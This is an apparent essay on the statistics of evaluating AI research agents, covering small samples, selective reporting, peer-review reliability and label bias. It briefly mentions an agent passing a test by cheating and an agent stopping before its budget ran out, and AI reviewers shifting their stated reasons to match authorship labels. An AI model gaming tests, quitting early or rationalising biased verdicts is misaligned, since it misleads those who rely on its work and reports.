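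The exaggeration can be very large. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* draws small samples from a large set of brain recordings and compares the results with those from the full data. In samples of 30, power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full data. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* shows that the exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. In samples of 30, 85% of the significant results were too large, while more than half of the non-significant ones were accurate. Averaging all the results would have given a much more accurate estimate than looking only at the significant ones.

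AI studies often report counts of successes, which can mislead in the same way even without a significance test. Suppose many teams each submit three AI-written papers, with a true acceptance rate of 10%, and publicize the trial only if at least one paper is accepted. About 27% of the teams would have something to announce, and they would all report acceptance rates of at least one in three, with an average of 37%. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to find a success more impressive because it came from so few tries, since luck and flexible analysis can also make a weak study succeed. Sceptics could also distort the record by publishing only trials in which every paper failed, which would make the published success rate zero whatever the true rate.

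### What one success or one failure proves

One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, although a few failures are not enough to show that it cannot. The success must be genuine, meaning that nobody gave the agent the key idea, the answer was not in its training data and the result holds up. Even then, one success is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. By the same calculation as for failures, one success in one case is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and two successes in two cases with any rate above 22%.

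A model that fails a task may still succeed on the next attempt, so one failure does not prove that it cannot do the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that several models attempted three times. Google's Gemini scored 0.10, 0.10 and then 0.70, so a tester who stopped after two runs would have concluded that the task was beyond it. Alibaba's Qwen fell from 0.80 on its first run to 0.10 on its third. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which looks more like a real inability, but three failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

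Small early differences may explain some of these swings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem usually diverged within the first few percent of the agent's text and then developed into different strategies. The score for a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though it averaged over hundreds of problems. A study with two problems has too few to average out this variation. The personas agent chose its method five hours into a six-day project, and it might have chosen another on a second try.

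Kirgis and colleagues are mostly careful here, but they write that leading models "cannot" answer open-ended research questions that take weeks, and call their results "early evidence" of this. "Early evidence" is fair, but "cannot" is too strong a claim to base on two questions. It resembles the inference from a few failures to a general impossibility that Nguyen criticized in the TabPFN paper.

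Failures are much better evidence against claims of reliability. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on nine questions out of ten would have only a 1% chance of failing on both of two fairly chosen questions. So the two-paper test is weak evidence that agents never succeed at this kind of work, but quite strong evidence against the claim that the tested ones almost always succeed.

### Hand-picked cases

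The cases need to be fairly chosen because every interval in this section assumes that they are random draws from the population the conclusion is about, an assumption Miller states explicitly. This is only approximately true of most benchmarks and often far from true of small studies. In the two-paper test, for example, the team picked both questions by hand from collaborators' papers.

Suppose that half of all research questions suit agents, which solve 60% of those and none of the rest. The overall success rate is then 30%. A team that picks only unsuitable questions will observe 0%, and picking a hundred of them would produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong rate. A team that prefers questions with a clear, testable answer might pick only suitable ones and observe 60%. Neither team could detect the error from its results alone.

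The choice of questions in the two-paper test may have made the task easier or harder for the agents. The questions had already led human researchers to a full paper, so they were answerable, which should have helped the agents, but more incremental questions might have been easier. The team also doesn't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined measures. The interval of 0% to 78% is already very wide, and it covers only the uncertainty about questions like these two.

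### Can depth make up for number?

Kirgis and colleagues list close reading of the agents' full logs among the strengths of their method. They would answer concerns about the small sample by saying that their two scores come with a detailed account of what went wrong, while a benchmark gives few explanations for its hundreds of scores.

Studying each case in depth makes its verdict more trustworthy. A log can show that an agent failed because a website was down, or that it passed a test by cheating. But the upper limit of 78% already assumes that both verdicts are correct, so it would stay the same even if an expert spent a year on each paper and removed all doubt about its quality.

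A log also contains many observations, but they are not independent. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review without changing its basic approach. This is good evidence about that run, but weaker evidence that the agent responds badly to criticism in general. All ten rounds concerned the same paper, and an agent that had settled on a weak idea in the first round was likely to keep defending it in the tenth. Repeated runs have the same problem. A log can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how common it is. Even if a behaviour appears in both of two cases, the data are compatible with a rate as low as 22%.

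The argument for studying a few cases in depth is strongest when researchers can identify a cause from the log that must also operate elsewhere. For example, anyone who understands how the OpenClaw scaffold conflicts with Anthropic's signatures can predict, without a hundred runs, that the combination will keep crashing until somebody fixes it. One well-understood case can support a general conclusion because the explanation does not depend on the research question.

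"Lack of creative problem solving" summarizes what the agents did and isn't an explanation of that kind. The coauthors disagreed about the cause. Finding out whether it is a general weakness requires looking at other tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues make a start by pointing to similar failures. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Researchers at Epoch AI found that leading models did not get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

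These parallels make the team's account more plausible, but the team chose them after seeing how its own agents had failed, and the failures are only broadly similar. A more convincing test would use the logs to predict a specific failure, such as stopping with most of the budget unspent, and then count how often it occurs across a few dozen new tasks. A program could count these failures even where only an expert could grade the research.

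## How far can one expert verdict on a paper be trusted?

The calculations so far have treated every verdict as correct. But experts often disagree, so a paper that one expert rejects might have passed with another. NeurIPS has twice measured how often this happens by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups. Each paper went through the whole process twice, with at least three reviewers each time, a reply from its authors and a final decision. These are the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

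| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the review process would have replaced about half of the conference's programme. The estimate of half is based on only about 40 accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again could be anything from 38% to a little over 60%.

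In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on 882 papers, each reviewed by two committees that did not know a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but consistency had not visibly changed.

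If two committees had each accepted papers at random at the actual average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees avoided only about a third of that disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement was harmless, because many papers were borderline. If near-misses count as agreement, the disagreement falls to 16.0%. The organisers asked the senior reviewers of split papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee was right.

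But not all the split papers were borderline. For 24 of them, each committee was unanimous, but in opposite directions. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for a talk or other special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

Rejections were overturned less often than acceptances, mostly because NeurIPS rejects most papers. A rerun would have accepted only 14.9% of the rejected papers, but a committee choosing at random would have accepted only 22.7% of them. Acceptances and rejections were both overturned about two thirds as often as chance would predict, so by this measure rejections are no more dependable than acceptances.

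Cortes and Lawrence have some separate evidence that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Seven years after the conference, they found no correlation between review scores and citations among the accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

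### Reliability

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation between papers that reflects something other evaluators would also see, rather than one evaluator's personal opinion. It equals the correlation between two independent evaluators' scores for the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the harshness, quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion 1.27, so half of the remaining variation was subjective and the reliability $r$ of a single score was 0.5.

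Averaging several scores helps because the shared part stays the same while the personal opinions partly cancel. With $k$ independent evaluators, the variance due to opinion shrinks to $1/k$ of its size, so the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If $r$ is 0.5, three evaluators raise the reliability to 1.5/2, or 0.75. Each additional evaluator then adds less, and it takes nine to reach 0.9.

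The estimate of 0.5 for the reliability of a single review is probably too high. If it were right, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 0.75. In 2014 the correlation was 0.55, and in 2021 it was 0.575 before the reviewers' discussions and 0.586 after them. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.3 for a single review. Cortes and Lawrence consider the 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with the model's prediction of 0.50 for two single reviews, whereas the committees' scores were averages of several reviews.

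*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) suggests why such models can be too optimistic. Reviewers of the same paper discuss it and adjust their scores towards each other, and the model wrongly counts this convergence as a shared perception of quality. Huang fitted a similar model to nine years of final scores at ICLR and attributed 38% to 58% of their variation to the papers. The model predicted that two committees of four would disagree on 21.9% of papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

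Scores from before the discussion avoid this problem. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. At least up to 2025, the decline seems to reflect fewer clear accepts and more papers near the threshold rather than careless reviewing, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. The same evaluators will look less reliable when the papers are similar in quality than when some are excellent and others terrible.

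A simpler measure gives a similar result. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed about the order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34.

| Reliability of one review | 2 reviews | 3 reviews | 5 reviews | 10 reviews |
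|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2014 model) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 (implied by the 2014 committees) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.192 (first round of ICLR 2027) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

### What one review can settle

In the two-paper test, each of the agents' papers received one score. How much that score can be trusted depends on its distance from the border between rejection and acceptance.

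Suppose that the border is at 3.5 on the six-point scale, that the average submission sits exactly on it, and that single scores have a standard deviation of one point. These are invented but plausible figures. An extreme score is usually partly luck, so the best guess at what a very large panel would say lies between the score and the average. For a score $d$ standard deviations below the border, the chance that the large panel would put the paper above the border is

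$$\Phi\left(-d\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Score from one evaluator | Chance if reliability is 0.5 | Chance if it is 0.3 | Chance if it is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 | 7% | 16% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 5% | 11% |

A score of 3 is very weak evidence for or against a paper. A score of 1 is good evidence against it, unless reviews are as unreliable as they were in the first round of ICLR 2027. The chance of a mistaken rejection falls below 5% only when the score is at least 1.6 standard deviations below the border if the reliability is 0.5, or 2.5 if it is 0.3.

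The agents' papers scored 2 and 1. With a reliability of 0.3, there is about a 21% chance that a large panel would have accepted at least one of them, and less than a 1% chance that it would have accepted both. Random disagreement is therefore unlikely to have reversed the overall result, although even one acceptance would have changed the study's conclusion.

These chances are probably too high for the two-paper test. They are based on the assumption that the agents' papers came from the same pool as ordinary submissions, but the agents' papers may well have been worse on average. The evaluators also knew the questions far better than a typical reviewer and spent longer on the papers, though nobody knows how much this improved their reliability. Kirgis and colleagues criticise conference review because its decisions are so random, but a conference averages at least three reviews per paper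 and they had only one. If an ordinary review has a reliability of 0.3, a single review by an original author would need a reliability of 0.56 to match the average of three ordinary reviews.

The evaluators rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, which is only slightly reassuring. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that in the first round of ICLR 2025, scores from two confident reviewers of the same paper correlated at about 0.20, compared with about 0.16 for two less confident reviewers.

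Having two members of each original team score separately would have given a first idea of how much such evaluators agree. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe, even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking the papers they had written together.

### Do experts agree about the reasons?

A review also contains reasons, which readers can check separately from the score. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human-written and AI-generated reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms.

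| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa is low for correctness despite the high raw agreement because the scientists judged most criticisms correct. Two people who assigned "correct" and "incorrect" at random in those proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided ratings. It is 0.82 for correctness but only 0.44 for significance.

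A second expert would probably accept a given criticism, since most criticisms hold up. But the low kappa means that experts agree poorly on *which* criticisms are wrong. They also often disagree about how much a correct criticism matters, and an overall score depends heavily on that.

Reviewers also tend to notice different problems. A second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms. A rejection based on a serious, checkable flaw is therefore more trustworthy than an acceptance by a single reviewer, who may have missed such a flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that in some of the split decisions of 2021, only one committee had spotted an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

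Other experts can check Nguyen's "proof by example" objection to the TabPFN paper, and they would probably accept it. But they might still disagree about whether the paper deserved a score of 1 or 3.

### Blind peer review as a test of AI

Ordinary blind review has the advantage that several people judge each paper, but they may know much less about the question than an original author does. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences use software to match papers to reviewers, who are often inexperienced or work on other topics, and that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line.

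The workshop trial of the AI Scientist, which *Nature* published in March 2026, used AI Scientist-v2. The team gave the system only the workshop's theme. When Yamada and colleagues picked the papers to submit, they checked that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and did what the idea required, and the formatting was correct. They did not edit the text. The workshop was looking for instructive negative results, and the successful manuscript reported one.

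That manuscript ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it. But if the average scores of two three-person panels correlate at 0.56, a new panel would accept a paper near the 45% mark about 76% of the time. A randomly chosen submission had a 70% chance of acceptance at this workshop. The reviews are therefore little evidence that the manuscript was better than a typical workshop paper.

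We also can't learn much about the system from one success in three. The exact 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from roughly 1% to 91%, so the system could fail almost every time or do better than the average human submitter. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at such a workshop.

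Zochi, a research system from the company Intology, met a higher standard when its paper was accepted to the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, or about 20%. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* puts the paper's final score in the top 8.2% of submissions. A score that far above the acceptance threshold is less likely to be due to luck than one close to it.

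It is harder to judge how much of the success was Zochi's own. Intology states that people supplied only a general research area and that Zochi chose the problem, developed the method and ran the experiments. People then made the figures, fixed the formatting and small writing errors, checked all the results and code, and reviewed the paper internally several times. They also answered the reviewers. Workshop reviewers had already accepted an earlier version.

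Answering reviewers can make a large difference. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 30% of their ratings after the first round and lowered only 1.5%. They also found that, among papers with a single low review among otherwise similar scores, the conference accepted 53% when the low score rose and 19% when it did not. The replies do not necessarily explain the whole gap, because some scores may have risen when the decision was already heading towards acceptance. Even so, Zochi's acceptance is evidence about a system working with capable people, and does not show whether the system could have defended its paper alone.

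### Undisclosed attempts

Developers who announce only their acceptances gain a lot from submitting more papers. If each paper has a chance $p$ of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance among $n$ papers is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten papers has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, and one that submits 22 has a 90% chance. A developer with a much better system, whose papers each have a 50% chance, is therefore less likely to have an acceptance to announce if it submits only one.

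Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's creators, estimated in Scientific American that the system produced a paper in 15 hours for about $140. Ten attempts at that price would cost only about $1,400, although papers good enough for a main conference might cost more.

The randomness of peer review makes the strategy more effective. In a simulation of ICLR 2027 by Arbuzov and colleagues, 22% of the accepted papers came from the bottom half of the pool. The overall acceptance rate was 32%, so a paper from the bottom half had about a 14% chance of acceptance. A system that submitted ten papers, distributed in quality like the others in that half, would therefore have about a 78% chance of getting at least one accepted.

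Neither of the two well-known cases appears to have involved submitting many papers and hiding the failures. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three submissions and said they had tried no other venue. Intology says it submitted only one paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish. But choosing the best paper before submission has a similar effect, and Intology does not say how many papers or projects it chose from.

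Human researchers have undisclosed failures too. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS did not accept in 2014 and found that 427 had later appeared at other venues. A researcher's list of publications rarely mentions earlier rejections. Comparing an AI system with people by acceptances would require knowing how many papers each had written, how many they had submitted and how often they had resubmitted after a rejection.

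## Does knowing that an AI did the work change the verdict?

Expert verdicts can be biased as well as inconsistent. In the two-paper test, the evaluators had already answered the same questions themselves, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Either fact could bias a verdict on its own. An expert who hasn't written about the question might mark a paper down because an AI wrote it, and an expert who has just finished her own paper might mark down a human rival's approach to the same question.

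A *label effect* is the change in people's verdicts caused only by telling them that an AI or a human did the work. Researchers measure it by showing people identical work under different labels.

### Identical work under different labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same dull story about a bus passenger 99 times, each time in a different style. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite the basic story in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people which of two versions, Queneau's or GPT-4's, matched a given style better. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task, and in a second experiment 14 models judged texts written by all 14. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's text:

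| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models, same texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 AI models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's versions. Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and those of the 13 AI models by 34.3 points, so replacing the human judges with AI judges would have made this bias worse.

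These percentages are hard to compare with a score out of six, but a standard model of paired comparisons can convert them. It assumes that the appeal of each text varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve, and that people pick whichever text appeals to them more. Swapping the labels helps one text and hurts the other, so the label counts twice. If a "human" label is worth $b$ standard deviations more than an "AI" label, then

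$$\frac{2b}{\sqrt{2}} = \Phi^{-1}(0.615) - \Phi^{-1}(0.478) \approx 0.35, \quad \text{so} \quad b \approx 0.25,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For people, the label was therefore worth about a quarter of a standard deviation. For the 13 AI models it was worth about 0.63.

The label seems to matter less when readers can check the work against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e". The English translation follows the ban, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Of the people who saw correct labels, 12 out of 31 chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 out of 33 who thought a human had written it. The AI models, by contrast, chose it more often when it was labeled as human work, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 with the correct label. About 30 people per group is too few to be sure of much, but the human readers were not more lenient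 about a plain error when they thought a human had made it.

The AI models also had to explain their choices. Haverals and Martin compared each model's verdicts on the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of cases, and its reasons usually changed to match. For example, a model might call a dialect authentic under a human label but exaggerated under an AI label. The human participants gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether theirs would have changed too. Still, a detailed and sensible-looking justification doesn't prove that the label had no influence.

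*Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists similar penalties for paintings, music and news headlines. But some experiments show no penalty. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The label had no reliable effect on how they rated the story, although they thought the "human" stories had taken much longer to write. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 85 readers, and comparing two of them would detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation only about 37% of the time. This result therefore does not contradict the one for literary style.

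*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that readers preferred AI-written relationship advice to human-written advice, whichever label it carried. But in one experiment, about 31% of participants failed a recall check, and many of them may not have noticed the label. The evaluators in the two-paper test almost certainly noticed it.

Todasco found that readers who liked AI were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, but attitudes to AI made no difference for stories labelled as human-written. An average label effect close to zero could therefore hide lower ratings from sceptics offset by higher ratings from enthusiasts. When only one person evaluates each paper, that person's attitude to AI matters more than the average effect.

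### Labels on research papers

Judging a machine learning paper is a different task from judging a short story, and there is much less evidence about it. In an early study, *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 17 experienced conference reviewers each read six short texts, some of them original abstracts and others versions that an AI had paraphrased or generated. The reviewers struggled to tell them apart, and their judgements stayed consistent across the kinds of text. But nobody told them who had written each text, so the study measured their reaction to AI writing, not to an AI label.

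In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts, some human-written and some AI-generated, and told half of the editors which kind they had. Three reviewers then voted on each edited abstract without learning where it came from, so the study does not show whether knowing would have changed their votes. The experiment's public registration, *Accepted with Revisions*, confirms that there were no separate treatment groups for reviewers.

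When the editors did not know the source, the reviewers accepted 70.6% of the abstracts that had started as AI text and 73.0% of the others. When the editors did know, the figures were 77.3% and 73.6%. The rise from 70.6% to 77.3% may be due to chance (p = 0.081), and if it is real, it comes from editors working differently when they knew the text came from an AI. The experiment suggests that reviewers don't strongly object to edited AI text when they don't know its source, but it can't show what they would do if they knew.

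Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this question in *LLM or Human?*. They recruited 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. One group knew whether each abstract was written by a human, written by an AI, or written by a human and edited by an AI. The other group had to guess. Knowing the source raised the average ratings of every kind of abstract, including those written entirely by an AI.

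This apparently favourable label effect comes from a comparison with readers who were not neutral. They had been asked to guess whether an AI was involved, which makes people look for signs of it, and they suspected AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract, even though the human-written ones all predated ChatGPT. Correct labels removed that suspicion from the human-written abstracts. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in them was 0.38 among readers who guessed and 0.78 among those who knew. Trust in the AI-written abstracts barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54, so they lost their lead over the human-written ones. Akpinar and colleagues did not test this contrast, and with 69 readers it could be due to chance.

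Their readers' comments also show why it is hard to learn about label effects from people's suspicions. One reader wrote of a human-written abstract, "not good academic writing perhaps written by an LLM". This reader formed a low opinion first and then suspected an LLM. Real peer review has the same problem. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that conference papers with a lot of detected AI text receive lower ratings on average, but those papers may simply be worse.

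The only large experiment with AI-use labels on full research papers used AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference, which requires authors to state how they used AI, and changed only that statement in each paper. Six AI reviewers, including models from Anthropic and Google, then wrote 23,652 reviews of the different versions, rating them from 0 to 10 in steps of two.

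Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text changed the average rating by between −0.48 and +0.03 points, depending on the reviewer. A statement that AI had done everything lowered the average rating in every case, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. The largest penalty came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating, and it fell from 4.12 to 0.51 when the model had to write a review first.

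The two-paper test resembles the harsher version, because the agents did all of the research. Leysen and colleagues point to earlier work on news, in which a label hurt mainly when readers took it to mean full automation. Their own "AI author" statement was also the only statement of AI use that did not say the human authors took responsibility for the content. A reviewer might reasonably object to that omission, whoever did the work.

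They know of no study that tests whether a statement that an AI did the work alone changes a *human* reviewer's rating. That experiment would settle the matter for a study like the two-paper test. Until someone runs it, estimates have to come from studies of people judging other things and of machines judging papers.

### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. A doctor who knows which patients received the new drug may see more improvement in them than a doctor who doesn't. In some trials, a blinded and an unblinded assessor have judged the same patients, so any systematic difference between their judgments must come from what the unblinded assessor knew.

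Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials in two reviews. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) covers 21 trials with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had improved. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by 36%. If a drug did nothing and half of the patients failed to improve with or without it, a bias of that size would make it look as though only 39% had failed to improve with the drug. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) covers judgements on a scale, such as the severity of symptoms. Unblinded assessors shifted the result by 0.23 standard deviations, which made the treatments look 68% more effective.

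Moustgaard and colleagues reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020). They compared trials with and without blinding across 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials and found no clear average difference.

Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two people's assessments of the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which also differed in their patients, doses and general quality. Those differences can hide a moderate bias, and the estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with one. The trials with two assessors were also unusual. Researchers are more likely to pay for a second, blinded assessor when the outcome is a matter of judgement and they already worry about bias, so the bias in those trials may be larger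 than in ordinary trials.

An average bias close to zero also doesn't mean that every trial is free of bias. Assessors who hope a treatment works will err in one direction, and those who distrust it will err in the other. Neither error is likely with a blood test, but grading a research paper is much more like forming a doctor's impression, so the trials with two assessors are probably the better guide here. They are a guide only to the size of the bias, because medical assessors usually favour the new treatment, while an evaluator of AI research could be biased in either direction.

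### Evaluators with their own answer

An evaluator's own expertise in the subject may also affect the verdict. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert evaluators, hid the applicants' names and measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own field (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals.

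The close experts may have given lower scores because they were protecting their territory or holding familiar work to a private standard. They may also have seen real weaknesses that outsiders missed, in which case the outsiders' scores were too high. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the close experts were unfair, because nobody knew how good the proposals really were.

An older experiment removes this ambiguity by holding the methods constant. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers judged the manuscript more harshly, including its methods, when the results contradicted their own views. Expertise cannot explain the harsher judgments of the methods, since there was no extra flaw to find.

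The TabPFN paper fits this pattern closely. It claimed that no detector could make use of the inner workings of these models, which implied that Viet Nguyen's own project could not work. Mahoney's result suggests that a reviewer in that position would be harder on the methods than a neutral one. David Africa's case is milder because the personas paper did not contradict his own paper, though he thought it missed the point of his work.

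Kirgis and colleagues argue that original authors are nevertheless the best judges, because they have spent months on the question and can tell in detail whether a paper makes progress on it. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) supports part of this argument. Li studied grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health and tried to separate reviewers' knowledge from their preferences. Reviewers favoured projects in their own area, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found, but also judged the quality of those projects more accurately. The gain in accuracy tended to outweigh the bias.

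Nguyen's review shows how knowledge of the field can help a reviewer. He recognised the agent's recommended detector as one of two published methods, named both, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described different procedures. He also asked why the agent had rebuilt a competing method from scratch when its code was public. A reviewer from another field could have spotted the inconsistency but would probably not have known the earlier papers.

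The agent's own AI referee also called the recommended method "off-the-shelf" and criticized the home-made reimplementations, so a grader did not need to have worked on the question to make those criticisms. The argument for expert graders also applies to people who know the wider field. Someone who had published on detecting shifts in data, but had never tried to build this kind of detector, would have known most of the same literature and had no competing answer to defend.

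The reviews also show some signs of fairness. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations. Africa wrote that good answers to his questions would raise his score. Nguyen was less flexible. He asked for tests on more real datasets but said they would not change his score unless the paper introduced a genuinely new detection method.

### Could bias have overturned the two rejections?

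Kirgis and colleagues answer the worry about bias by saying that the papers were unambiguously poor. Readers can use the measured effects to check whether that answer is good enough.

On the evaluation form, a 4 is a borderline accept. The personas paper scored 2, so bias would have had to lower its score by two full levels to prevent its acceptance. The TabPFN paper scored 1, so bias would have had to lower its score by three. Evaluators round to whole numbers, so the true gaps could be as small as about one level for the personas paper and two for the TabPFN paper. The table compares these gaps with the effects measured elsewhere. Its first two rows assume, as before, that expert scores have a standard deviation of one point.

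| Evidence | Judges | Penalty in levels (of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Literary texts (Haverals and Martin) | People | 0.25 |
| Medical outcomes on a scale (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013) | People | 0.23 |
| Papers with experiments run by an AI agent (Leysen and colleagues) | AI models | 0 to 0.24 |
| Papers entirely by an AI (Leysen and colleagues) | AI models | 0.11 to 2.06 |

Most of these effects are far too small to change the verdict. Only two of the six AI reviewers gave penalties above 0.26 levels, and only when the paper was described as written entirely by AI. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a penalty of 2.06 levels. Adding that back would be just enough to turn the personas paper's 2 into an acceptance, but not the TabPFN paper's 1. However, Gemini gave that penalty when it rated the paper without writing a review. Africa and Nguyen both wrote long reviews, so the closer comparison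 is Gemini's penalty after writing a review, which was 0.26 levels.

However, these are averages, and a small average penalty can include a few very large ones. When Gemini 4 Argon gave ratings alone, the agent statement lowered its rating for 44 papers, raised it for 8 and left the other 95 unchanged. If human evaluators are similarly uneven, and an average penalty of a quarter of a level comes entirely from people who take off two levels, then one evaluator in eight takes off two levels. If Africa was one of them, the personas paper would have deserved a 4.

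Bias can also combine with bad luck. The last section estimated the chance that a large panel would accept a paper that one expert had rejected, for a single review with a reliability of 0.3. Adding the suspected penalty back to each score before repeating the calculation shows how much the two problems can do together:

| Penalty from bias, in levels | Personas paper accepted | TabPFN paper accepted | At least one accepted |
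|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 7% | 26% |
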